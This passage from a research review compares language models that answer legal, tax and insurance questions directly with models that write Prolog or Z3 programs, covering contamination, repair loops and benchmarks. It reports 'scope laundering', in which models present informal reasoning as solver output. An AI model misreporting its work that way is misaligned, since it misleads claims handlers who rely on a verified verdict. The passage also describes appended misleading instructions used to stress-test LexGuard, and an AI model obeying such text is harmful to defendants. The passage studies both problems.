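| Tax right, or too low by less than that | $0 |

The $270 is what an average American spends on filing, according to the US tax authority, and the 20% is the statutory penalty for a substantial understatement. For Alice and Bob, an answer of $12,598 would cost $2,000 in overpaid tax, an answer of $8,598 would cost nothing, and an answer of $598 would bring a $2,000 penalty.

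| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Cost per filer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | Direct, two answers agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 |
| GPT-5 | Own rules | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | Supplied rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5 | Supplied rules, two answers agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Direct, two answers agree | 41 | 17 | 42 | $3,472 |
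| o3 | Own rules | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 | Supplied rules | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct, two answers agree | 42 | 13 | 45 | $197 |
| GPT-4.1 | Own rules | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 | Supplied rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1 | Supplied rules, two answers agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |

A system that refused every case would cost $270 per filer. GPT-5's direct answers were right 76 times out of 100 and still cost more than that. The best result, $15.78, came from GPT-5 with supplied rules. (The paper's text credits this figure to two agreeing runs, but its results table gives $29.28 for those.)

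The cost depends heavily on a few large errors. GPT-4.1 with supplied rules made eight mistakes, which together cost about $23,400. Requiring two runs to agree left five mistakes, which together cost about $230, so the extra refusals were well worth their cost. For GPT-5, the same requirement removed three mistakes, but the formula had already assigned those three a cost of zero, so the extra refusals only raised the total. Running GPT-5 once is therefore cheaper, but a taxpayer who wants a correct return might prefer two runs.

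These amounts don't apply to ordinary taxpayers. The average tax due in SARA's original release was about $82,000, and one case exceeded $2.2 million, so an error can be far larger than an average filer's tax bill. The formula also assumes that the authorities catch every substantial understatement and that nobody recovers an overpayment. The ranking of the systems is more informative than the dollar amounts, but even the ranking is rough, because the 90% margin on GPT-5's direct cost of $299 is plus or minus $288.

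Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at direct answers, but often worse at translating facts into Prolog. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, got 22 cases right when it answered directly and 78 when it translated the facts into Prolog and the rules were supplied. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, fell from 74 to 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning training teaches a model to imitate the steps that Prolog would run, when the task is only to copy a format. The smaller open models could hardly write a working program. Four models with 32 or 70 billion parameters got at most two cases right when they had to write the rules themselves.

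Supplying the rules also makes the test easier because, as with Aethis's Eligibility Module, the same rules define the correct answers. The 100 tax cases recombine the true-or-false cases, so a retrieved example may share facts with the case being tested.

### Programs written from tax forms

*Law And Order* reports a comparison with much newer models, in which nobody supplies the rules. The test uses complete tax returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), where the best model of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns entirely right by direct calculation. The programs here are first drafts, which the models wrote from the official forms and instructions in one pass:

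| Model | Direct | Direct with web search | First-draft program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% |

The methods may have been tested on different sets of returns. Every direct score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 returns, while every program score is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40. The paper reports 51. This discrepancy can't explain GPT-6's result, because even if all 19 of its correct direct answers were among the 40 returns, its direct score on them would have been 48%. For Claude Opus 5.5, a first-draft program did worse than a direct answer with web search, so writing code doesn't always improve results.

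The programs do better partly because they are more precise. *TaxCalcBench* notes that models often calculate tax from bracket percentages instead of using the large official lookup table, which puts the result off by a few dollars. When GPT-6 answers directly, its score rises from 38% to 54% under more lenient marking, while its program scores 95% either way. Tax forms are also unusually well suited to programming because they already break the law into numbered cells.

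### Do models reason or translate?

SARA has been online since 2020, so newer models may have seen its questions and answers in training, which is called contamination. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this inflates scores and whether a solver makes models rely less on memory.

Their survey of earlier work concludes that standalone reasoning models are the most accurate, which seems to contradict the results with supplied rules. One reason is that the survey compares results from different tasks. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.8% of SARA's true-or-false questions correctly without a solver. SOLAR, the solver-based system in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), was tested on the harder task of calculating tax, and its answers were within 10% of the correct amount in at most 87.5% of the 96 cases.

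The other reason looks like a mistake in the survey's column for Prolog with correct rules, which lists 50 right answers for GPT-5 and 38 for GPT-4.1. Those figures belong to a much more cautious set-up, which accepted an answer only if a program with the model's own rules and a program with supplied rules agreed. With supplied rules alone, Prolog beats direct answering for four of the five models in the survey, all except DeepSeek-R1.

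Kordjamshidi and colleagues then ran their own comparison, in which they gave the solver SARA's hand-written rules and had each model translate the facts. GPT-4o rose from 10% to 82% on the tax calculations and GPT-4.1 from 42% to 81%. The strongest models gained less, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 81% to 88% and GPT-5.1 from 82% to 83%. These runs didn't use the five retrieved examples, so most of GPT-4.1's similar improvement in the earlier study probably came from the rules.

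To measure contamination, the team showed each model a SARA case among close paraphrases and asked which wording was the original. After correction for guessing and for a preference for certain answer positions, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. The quiz may overstate memorisation, because a model could also pick the original for its more natural wording. Models with higher quiz scores did not always do better on the tax calculations. GPT-5.1 had the best direct score on these, although its quiz score was well below that of GPT-5.2.

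A stronger test is to change the questions. The team altered amounts in the cases by up to 30%, altered numbers in the statutes, and paraphrased the cases that need no calculation. The table shows averages over twelve models:

| Questions and alteration | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Prolog, original | Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax; facts and rules changed | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
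| True or false, with calculation; facts and rules changed | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| True or false, no calculation; paraphrased | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

Direct answers lost much more accuracy than Prolog when the numbers changed. Memorisation is one explanation, but it doesn't fit every model. Gemini 3 Pro, the most contaminated model according to the quiz, lost 8 points on the tax calculations, while GPT-5.1 lost 16. The altered true-or-false questions may also be inherently harder, because their false statements differ from the correct tax by only 1–5%.

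The comparison also favours Prolog because the researchers updated the Prolog rules themselves when they changed a number in the statute. A model answering directly had to read and apply the new rule, while a model using the solver only had to translate the same facts as before. The results are therefore good evidence that models translate facts more reliably than they calculate tax, but they don't show that a model could turn an amended statute into correct code.

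Some solver scores fell anyway. When only the rules changed, o4-mini's score on the tax calculations dropped from 85% to 69%. Its translations may have contained errors that made no difference under the old rules, but the drop could also be due to variation between runs.

On questions that need no calculation, the solver made answers worse by about ten points. This may be because a model reading plain text can handle an oddly worded fact, while a program needs every fact in exactly the expected form. If the translation omits a fact, Prolog returns "false".

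### Files that contradict themselves

A correct program can also run on inconsistent facts. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, inserted contradictions into SARA tax cases, for example by stating that Alice and Bob file jointly and also separately. They tested six models on 91 clean cases, 78 with a necessary number missing and 108 with a contradiction. The models could return an amount or decline to answer, and the experiment used no solver.

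Four of the models came within 10% of the correct amount in 89–97% of the clean cases. When a number was missing, they almost never returned the original answer, although they sometimes returned zero or an invented amount. When an inserted sentence contradicted the other facts, they declined to answer at most 15% of the time and gave the original answer in 63–76% of cases, so a tax office using those answers would get no warning that the facts conflicted.

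In a separate call, Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The four accurate models now flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. The researchers used this check as a gate that withholds the answer whenever the model reports a contradiction. Across all six models, the gated systems declined 71–83% of the contradictory cases and lost at most 5.1 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones.

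Running the calculation three times and refusing whenever the results disagreed was a poor substitute. It would have caught only 11–35% of the contradictions, because a model tends to ignore the same sentence each time. Most of the models also ran at settings that keep variation low, which makes disagreement rarer. The gate was weakest on cases stating that someone has a child and no dependents. The accurate models flagged 30–59% of these, and some of the misses are defensible, since a child counts as a dependent only after passing tests of age and support.

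The gate's value depends on how many files contain contradictions. Suppose 20 files in 1,000 do. With GPT-5 mini, the gate would block about 15 answers based on contradictory files, but would also withhold about 50 correct answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would block about as many and withhold no correct answers. The same method doesn't work for missing facts, because the models called 80% of the clean cases incomplete.

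Running the rules in Prolog wouldn't necessarily expose such a conflict. Holzenberger and Van Durme print the Prolog facts for a couple who file separately, and none of those facts records the separate filing. The program infers it from the absence of a joint return. If a case file stated that the couple filed both separately and jointly, a faithful translation would add the joint return, and the program would compute the joint tax without flagging the contradiction. A solver such as Z3 can detect the conflict, but only if someone has encoded both statements and the rule that they exclude each other.

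### Criminal charges under a solver's constraints

Criminal judgments are harder to formalise than tax because a judge has discretion over the sentence. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents L4L (called L4M in its first version), a system for Chinese criminal cases that uses Z3 to limit what a language model may decide.

Before any case arrives, a language model translates articles of the criminal code and official interpretations into Z3 constraints, which the team tests on decided cases. Then, as in LexGuard, prosecution and defence models extract facts and propose articles for each suspect. The prosecution model is instructed to maximise conviction and the defence model to maximise acquittal. A neutral model turns both lists into constraints. Z3 discards articles that don't fit the facts and finds which clause of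 each remaining article applies, which determines the range of penalties. If nothing fits, a repair loop revises the constraints. Finally, a "judge" model reads the remaining articles, similar past cases and both sides' arguments, and chooses a sentence within that range.

The solver looks for clauses that are compatible with the facts, starting with the most severe. A clause can be compatible with the facts even if they don't prove that it applies. For example, if the weight of a drug were blank, even the clause for the largest quantities would fit. L4L avoids blanks by giving every field a default value, but that value can be wrong.

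The paper's worked example contains an extraction error. A defendant hands over 10 grams of MDMA, but the models acting as prosecution and defence both record 6 grams. The error doesn't change the penalty range because the relevant threshold is 20 grams. If the threshold had been 8 grams, Z3 would have validated the wrong range. Setting the two models against each other didn't catch the error because both made it.

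The team uses LeCaRDv2, a collection of 55,192 Chinese criminal cases, and LEEC, from which it prepared 947 entries, one per suspect. A third set contains cases with altered facts. The baselines include general models, two Chinese legal models and GPT with retrieval. The first version, which ran on GPT-4o, gave these results:

| System | F1, general provisions | F1, specific offences | Average sentencing error |
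|---|---|---|---|
| Full L4M | 0.35 | 0.75 | 17.3 months |
| L4M without the defence model | 0.30 | 0.63 | 20.0 months |
| L4M without Z3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 25.3 months |
| GPT with retrieval | 0.15 | 0.65 | 25.3 months |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.18 | 0.70 | 24.7 months |
| Claude 4 Sonnet alone | 0.24 | 0.69 | 16.0 months |

General provisions cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending, and specific provisions define the offences. Removing the Z3 solver appears to lower the scores most, but the scores for that ablation are identical to those for GPT with retrieval. If the team reused that baseline as the ablation, it also lacks the prosecution and defence models, so the loss can't be attributed to Z3 alone.

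Claude 4 Sonnet alone predicted prison sentences slightly better than the full L4M system. L4M had a clear lead only when the researchers supplied the correct articles of law, with an average error of 12.1 months against 14.9 for the next best model. On the altered cases, L4M identified 56.3% of the provisions affected by a change, barely more than DeepSeek-V3's 55.9%.

The advantage has since shrunk. In the March 2026 version, L4L's average sentencing error was 8.30 months, against 8.78 for GPT-5.2 alone. A better base model seems to have improved accuracy far more than the solver did. Chen and colleagues also value L4L's record of which articles it applied and why, which a defence lawyer could well want even without a gain in accuracy.

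### Better answers or more refusals

A system that refuses to answer when its program crashes gets some of its reliability from caution, which a simpler method could also provide. The tax experiment of Jurayj and colleagues allows a fair comparison because it includes a version without Prolog that asks for two direct answers and refuses if they differ. GPT-5 got 73 cases right and nine wrong with that version, compared with 86 right and nine wrong with supplied rules. The 13 extra correct answers can't come from refusing, since the version with supplied rules refused less often.

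Models usually did worse with rules they wrote themselves than when they simply answered twice. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both got fewer cases right and more wrong. DeepSeek-R1 made two fewer errors but also gave 28 fewer correct answers. Only o3 did clearly better with its own program, getting 75 cases right instead of 41 with slightly fewer errors. GPT-6's tax forms are a more recent success of this kind. A score that counts only correct returns gives no credit for refusing.

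The contradiction gate is at the other extreme, because it never corrects an answer and helps only by withholding some. L4M was selective about statutes instead of cases, and it improved mainly by discarding wrong articles. For specific offences, 78% of the articles it proposed were correct, against 67% for GPT-4o alone, while the share of applicable articles it found stayed at about 72%.

Most of the large gains in correct answers depended on rules that people had already translated into code and checked. A tax authority can spread the cost of that work over millions of returns, but an insurer with hundreds of policy wordings has fewer claims to spread it over and would need models that can write the code themselves.

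## Experiments with repair loops

A model that writes its own rules as code will get some of them wrong at the first attempt, and a repair loop gives it more attempts. Extra attempts raise the success rate even if the model learns nothing from its failures. A researcher can isolate the effect of repair by starting from identical failed drafts and varying only the feedback, or by comparing five rounds of repair with five fresh attempts. Few legal studies make either comparison. Most report only the finished system, so their results combine the effects of repair with those of retrieval, a solver or a better prompt.

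### What the feedback can reveal

The scan clause from the first section shows how much the feedback can differ:

| Source of feedback | Example | What it reveals | Available for a new claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | `emergency_symptom` has no definition | The code does not run | Yes |
| Solver conflict | "12 days of physiotherapy" and "at least 30 days" cannot both be true | Two encoded statements contradict each other | Yes |
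| Known right answer | The program refused a claim that the insurer should pay | The verdict is wrong | No |
| A model's criticism | "The rule leaves out the emergency exception" | Any kind of mistake, including imaginary ones | Yes |

Known answers are the most useful feedback, but a new claim has none because its verdict is what the program is meant to determine. Developers can use known answers only on closed or invented claims, to repair a program before insurers use it on new ones.

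Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, use known answers in this way for questions about images. A language model adds logic rules to an existing program, and examples with known answers show whether the new rules work. When they don't, the model revises them using feedback from the solver. The program then uses the finished rules to answer questions about other images. Strategies of this kind helped stronger models considerably but sometimes hindered smaller ones.

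A score is misleading when a study uses the correct label for each test question to repair the model's answer, then counts the repaired answer as correct. On a yes-or-no question, even telling the model only to "try again" reveals the answer, because only one other answer is left.

### Error messages and contract clauses

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested repair from error messages on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. In each of 610 examples, the model reads a clause and a statement, and decides whether, by strict logic, the clause guarantees the statement, rules it out or leaves it open. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This leaves open whether use is limited to purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. Many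 lawyers would probably read the two restrictions as equivalent.

The models translated each clause and statement into logic and wrote Python code to run it in the Z3 solver. Z3 checked whether the clause could be true while the statement was false. If that was impossible, the clause guaranteed the statement. When the code failed, the model received the code and the error message and tried again, for up to three rounds. If the code still failed, the team marked the program invalid.

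| Model | Direct answer correct | Model's own verdict from the logic correct | Z3's verdict correct | Still invalid after repair | Z3 correct, valid programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% | 57% |
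| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% | 52–59% |

The last column follows from the two before it if invalid programs count as wrong. Llama has a range because the paper gives two different accuracies for it. After repair, between a quarter and almost half of the programs that ran returned the wrong verdict. Claude's share may be lower, since a separate breakdown of its wrong verdicts adds up to only 12%. Claude was the only model whose solver verdicts were more accurate than its direct answers. Two of the five models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably write better code.

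Wang and colleagues don't report how many programs ran before repair, so their figures show what remained broken afterward but not how much the loop helped. One of their examples shows why error messages are weak feedback. A model translating a clause that requires a party to return all materials on request added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause doesn't contain. Additions like these are valid logic, so they produce no error message for the loop to act on.

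The team also asked each model to give the verdict the solver would return for the logic. The models often answered "guaranteed" or "ruled out" when the solver, Z3, returned "left open". This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen with invalid programs excluded. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because the model presents informal reasoning as solver output. A claims handler who reads that a solver confirmed a verdict should therefore ask for the solver's log.

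Yet the models' verdicts were more accurate than Z3's, even when only valid programs are counted. If a translation omits an assumption that the conclusion needs, Z3 returns "left open", while a model reading the same logic may supply the assumption itself. The reverse, where Z3 correctly found a guarantee or contradiction that the model missed, happened in only 0.7–4.4% of cases. Some of the errors are also debatable. Two trained annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly about whether a clause guaranteed a statement or left it open.

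### Known answers in DeonticBench

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks from four bodies of rules. The tax tasks are the SARA cases from the previous section. The airline tasks are to calculate a passenger's total baggage fee, the housing tasks are yes-or-no questions about US state law, and the immigration tasks are to determine whether an appeal succeeded. Each task has a reference program in Prolog.

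A repair loop produced these reference programs. OpenAI's o3 wrote a program for each task, and the program passed only if it ran without warnings and gave the known right answer (the "gold label"). If it failed, o3 received its code and Prolog's output and made a second attempt. If that failed too, the team discarded the task. The reference programs are all correct because the team kept only those that passed, so their accuracy doesn't measure how often a model would succeed on a new case.

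Matching the known answer is weak evidence that a yes-or-no program uses the right rules, and yes-or-no housing questions make up 85% of the benchmark. A program with the wrong rule would match half of the labels if it did no better than chance. If a program ran without errors but gave the wrong answer, o3 could also infer that the other answer was right. Most of the reference programs may still be sound, because the instructions forbade writing the answer into the program and experts checked a sample for missing conditions and leaked labels.

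The team also uses gold labels to train a model. A program that runs and gives the right answer earns a reward of 1. A program that crashes can earn up to 0.2 if it resembles the reference, while one that runs and gives the wrong answer earns nothing. This ranks a silent error below such a crash, whereas a repair loop that stops as soon as the code runs accepts the silent error and tries to fix the crash. Training raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on hard baggage questions from 16% to 60% when the prompt included worked examples. On hard tax calculations, its score stayed below 10%.

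In the main test, the models received no feedback and had no chance to repair their programs. They wrote both the rules and the facts as code, or answered directly. The scores below are for small sets of hard questions. They are accuracies for tax amounts and baggage, and macro-F1 for the rest:

| Hard questions | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, program | GPT-5.1, program with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude, program | Claude, program with examples |
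|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Tax, true or false | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Housing | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |

For both models, programs did better than direct answers on housing and worse on true-or-false tax questions. Many of the margins of error exceed 10 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that either method is better. The selection of hard questions also puts programs at a disadvantage, because the team started from tasks on which at least one program by o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed and did not select for failures of direct answers.

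All eight general-purpose models scored below random guessing on the housing questions when they answered directly, which suggests that some questions are misleading or some reference answers are wrong. Claude's 7.2 on immigration may partly reflect its formatting, because the scoring software marks unreadable answers as wrong.

Dou and colleagues also examined the tasks on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. Simple programming bugs caused at most 7% of these failures in tax, baggage and housing, and 23–42% in immigration. Applying the wrong rule caused over 90% of the housing failures, and wrongly encoded facts were the most common cause in tax calculations. A loop driven by error messages could have repaired some of the immigration programs but almost none in the other three areas.

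### A solver conflict in a criminal case

LexGuard, the system by Chen and colleagues for Chinese criminal law, uses conflicts found by Z3 as its feedback. In their worked example from Nanchang, a man received a message asking for 1,000 yuan worth of drugs and delivered 2 grams of methamphetamine that afternoon. Police arrested him ten weeks later and he confessed. His record included administrative detentions and compulsory detoxification for drugs, but the case text mentions no earlier prison sentence. The loop works as follows:

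1. **Retrieve the constraints.** The prosecution and defence models both propose Article 347 on drug trafficking and Article 67 on surrender and confession. The prosecution adds Article 65 on repeat offenders, and the defence adds Article 64 on confiscation. The system looks up the formal conditions of all four.
2. **Encode the facts.** A model turns both sides' accounts into fields that match those conditions, such as the act (selling), the quantity (under 10 grams) and whether the defendant has served an earlier sentence.
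3. **Run Z3.** For Article 347, Z3 tries the most severe clause first. The clauses for larger quantities don't fit, and neither does the one for small quantities in serious circumstances. The clause for small quantities in ordinary circumstances fits, which limits the prison term to three years.
4. **Return any conflict.** If the statements cannot all be true, Z3 returns an "unsat core", a set of statements that contradict one another.
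5. **Re-examine.** The models return to the case text to correct a fact, or they correct the formal rule. The loop ends when the statements are consistent or Z3 has rejected every proposed article.

In this example Z3 accepted all four articles and found no conflict, so the system skipped the last two steps and proposed two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. But both sides had recorded earlier convictions and a voluntary surrender, neither of which appears in the case text. The system therefore applied the repeat-offender article, which calls for a heavier punishment, because of an invented fact. Z3 found no contradiction because the prosecution and the defence had made the same mistake, as they had with the wrong drug weight in L4L.

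If the defence had recorded that the man had never served a prison sentence, Z3 could have returned that statement along with the prosecution's claim that he had. The models would then have had a specific reason to reread the record and drop Article 65. But the loop stops once the statements agree, whether or not they are true. It can also reach agreement by changing a correct legal rule to fit a wrong fact.

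The instructions to the models make conflicts rarer. As in L4L, the model must fill unsettled fields with defaults, so Z3 usually receives a default value in place of missing information. The printed prompt that asks the defence model to choose articles also tells it to support the prosecution. This may be only an error in the paper, but if the system used the prompt as printed, it would have weakened the disagreement that the loop depends on.

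### Relevant and irrelevant changes

Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases to test whether LexGuard responds to changes that matter. An edit might add a surrender, a bribery intermediary or a larger amount of money. For changes that shouldn't matter, they appended misleading text, such as an invented legal authority or an order to reach a certain verdict. The table compares LexGuard with GPT-5.2, the model it runs on:

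| Measure | LexGuard | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right articles after a relevant change | 77.0% | 69.1% | 73.6% |
| Same articles after misleading text | 26.0% | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Right both before and after misleading text | 15.7% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Right answers that misleading text turned wrong | 49.9% | 56.3% | 53.6% |

LexGuard handled relevant changes better, although worked examples alone closed more than half of the gap. The breakdown by edit type covers only 296 pairs, so the test may have been much smaller than the dataset.

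Misleading text remained a serious problem for LexGuard, changing its answer about three times in four. Its large lead in the third row comes mostly from being right more often before the attack. The last two rows imply that it initially had exactly the right articles in about 31% of cases, compared with about 2% for GPT-5.2 alone. When they started with the right articles, the two were almost equally easy to mislead. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of a defendant's wealth or gender, because the attacks added false authorities and instructions without changing personal details.

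In the ablations, the full system had an F1 of 79.0 for articles that define specific offences. The score fell to 69.6 without the defence model, 67.5 without the debate over similar articles, and 61.0 without Z3. No version kept Z3 and removed only the repair loop, so the 18-point drop without Z3 can't be divided between checking the articles and returning conflicts. The full system's gain over GPT-5.2 alone was either 9 points or 3.5, because GPT-5.2 scored 69.9 in this comparison but 75.5 in the paper's main results. The full system used about ten model calls per case, which took 107 seconds and cost 8 US cents.

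### Criticism from the same model

In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) describe a loop in which the same model assesses and rewrites a text. The model scores the text from 0 to 1 for compliance with thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal instruments. If the score is 0.80 or lower, the model receives its own explanation of the problem and rewrites the text, up to three times. If the rewrites fail, a human reviewer takes over.

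The researchers tested only the scoring step, so they did not measure how much this loop contributes. The scoring step classified all 15 test texts correctly, but a perfect result on so few texts is compatible with a true accuracy of 80%. The texts were also easy to classify. None was a borderline case, and one of the ten non-compliant texts announced a total embargo on medicines for civilians.

The design gives some reasons to doubt the criticism. The model sees the same short summary of the law for every text, drawn from three passages that the system retrieved once with a general question about key points. Its criticism of a privacy notice may therefore not be based on any privacy law. The loop also rewrites the document rather than the assessment, so it could remove a statement that the company sells customer data even though the company still sells it. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault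 say that a future test should check whether rewrites preserve the original meaning.

They also found that the loop wrongly uses the score from before the third rewrite to decide whether to call a human reviewer, so a successful third rewrite still goes to a person. This takes up a reviewer's time unnecessarily, but it is safer than letting a failed rewrite through without review.

### Evidence from software engineering

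Two experiments from a field outside law separate the effects of repair from those of retrieval. In both, a model turns a plain-language description into a program, as it would with an insurance clause.

In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write analysis programs for ROOT, a particle physics software package. They took 113 programs that failed at the first attempt and tried to repair each one with two methods, allowing up to five rounds. One method gave the model only the error output. The other could also retrieve parts of ROOT's source code relevant to the error.

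Repair using only error output fixed 67 of the 113 programs (59.3%), and adding retrieval raised this to 88 (77.9%). Both methods started from identical programs, so the difference is good evidence that targeted retrieval helps during repair. A law firm might get a similar benefit by retrieving a missing definition when a program fails on an undefined term.

"Repaired" here means that the program ran and its output showed no sign of failure. A language model also compared the final programs with reference solutions for 85 of the tasks. It passed 51.8% of the programs after repair from error output alone and 65.9% after repair with retrieval. These pass rates cover fewer tasks than the repair rates, so subtracting them from the repair rates doesn't give the number of silent errors. But at least four of the 88 programs that ran cleanly after repair with retrieval must have failed the comparison,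 and the number could be much higher.

Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, tested a task closer to writing rules as code. An Android Lint check is a small program that scans an app's source files and warns about one kind of fault, such as a random number generator that always starts from the same value. The models received short descriptions of 113 checks and had to write the code. The table shows the share of checks that passed all their tests:

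| Model | Five fresh attempts, best prompt | One attempt and up to four repairs | Repairs with retrieved documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 37.2% | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 48.7% | 49.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8% | 66.4% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.6% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

Repair beat fresh attempts by 13 to 19 points for three of the models and by less than one point for Kimi. The fresh attempts used a setting that makes answers more varied, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Retrieval added another 4 to 19 points, mostly by helping programs compile, or pass the computer's first check of the code. With both repair and retrieval, the pass rate across all four models rose from 25% at the first attempt to 50% at the second and 71.5% by the fifth. When the researchers gave Gemini five more attempts at the 16 checks that compiled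 but still failed, none succeeded.

The feedback in this loop came from tests with known answers, which are not available for a live insurance claim. The models never saw the test code, but they saw which tests failed and how. The same tests produced the final scores, so some programs may fit those tests better than they fit the rule. The researchers looked for programs that simply contained the expected test outputs and found none.

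In the set-ups with retrieval, 1,261 programs compiled, and 665 of them passed their tests without feedback from a failed test. Without known answers to test against, the loop would have stopped as soon as a program compiled, and 47% of the accepted programs would have been wrong. Feedback from the tests repaired 260 of the 596 faulty programs and reduced that share to 27%. Across all the set-ups with repair, 87% of the programs that compiled but never passed had missed a fault they should have reported; the equivalent in law would be an exclusion that never applies.

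This partly supports the earlier warning that repair can fill a system with silent errors. That warning assumed a loop that acts only on crashes. In the Android experiment, the tests also caught silent errors, so the share of running programs that were wrong fell. Making more programs compile did not noticeably add silent errors either. Retrieving the reference documentation cut the number of programs that never compiled from 54 to 17 out of 452, while the number that compiled but failed stayed between 108 and 116. But those programs also had test feedback. The contract experiment had only error messages and a basic consistency check, which is closer to the position of an insurer with a new policy. For most of the models in that experiment, at least a quarter of the running programs were wrong.

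## Insurance experiments: coverage programs and retrieval in claim handling

Insurance policies are well suited to being written as programs because they consist largely of conditions, deadlines and exclusions. Two early experiments used a simplified version of Chubb's Hospital Cash Benefit policy. It pays customers who go to hospital because of sickness or accidental injury. It doesn't pay customers aged 80 or over, and it excludes harm from skydiving or from service in the military, police or fire brigade.

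The hardest clause to encode is a deadline. Within seven months of the start date, the customer must send confirmation of a medical check-up that took place in the first six. Until the seven months are up, the condition counts as pending and the policy stays in force. Kant, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Equitable Access to Justice*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, translate the policy into Prolog with no hints about how to structure the code. The version by o1-preview works like this, with all times in days since the policy began:

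```prolog
% Still pending when the customer goes to hospital
condition_ok(Hospital, _, _) :- Hospital < 213.

% Or satisfied in time
condition_ok(_, Visit, Confirmed) :-
    0 =< Visit, Visit =< 183,
    Visit =< Confirmed, Confirmed =< 213.
```

GPT-4o left out the seven-month deadline, and its rule for a pending condition still required the check-up. In each of ten trials, GPT-4o and o1-preview each wrote a new program and translated nine yes-or-no questions into queries for it. On average, o1-preview's programs answered 7.5 of the nine questions correctly, and GPT-4o's answered 2.4. GPT-4o scored zero in four trials because of syntax errors, but even in the other six it averaged only four correct answers.

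### Nine questions, answered three ways

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, added the missing comparison with direct answers. They also tested a guided version, in which the prompt listed the facts that any claim would supply, under names such as `claim_hospitalization_reason`. The table shows average accuracy over ten trials for direct answers and unguided programs, and over five programs per model for the guided version:

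| Model | Direct answer | Unguided program | Guided program |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (o1 when guided) | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 73% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 56% | – |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 50% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% | 41% | – |
| o3-mini | – | – | 100% |

Six of the seven models did worse with their own programs than when answering directly. The correct answer to five of the nine questions is "no", so a program that always returned "no" would have scored 56%, more than Llama or Mistral.

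One question concerns a serving police officer who went to hospital after being bitten on the ankle by a son. The customer had confirmed the check-up six months after the start date, so the policy was in force. The bite counts as an accidental injury, and it had nothing to do with police work, so the insurer should pay. Answering directly, every model except o1-preview refused this claim in all ten trials. In a program, the mistake comes down to one condition:

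```prolog
excluded(Claim) :- police_officer(Claim).          % wrong
excluded(Claim) :- cause(Claim, police_service).   % right
```

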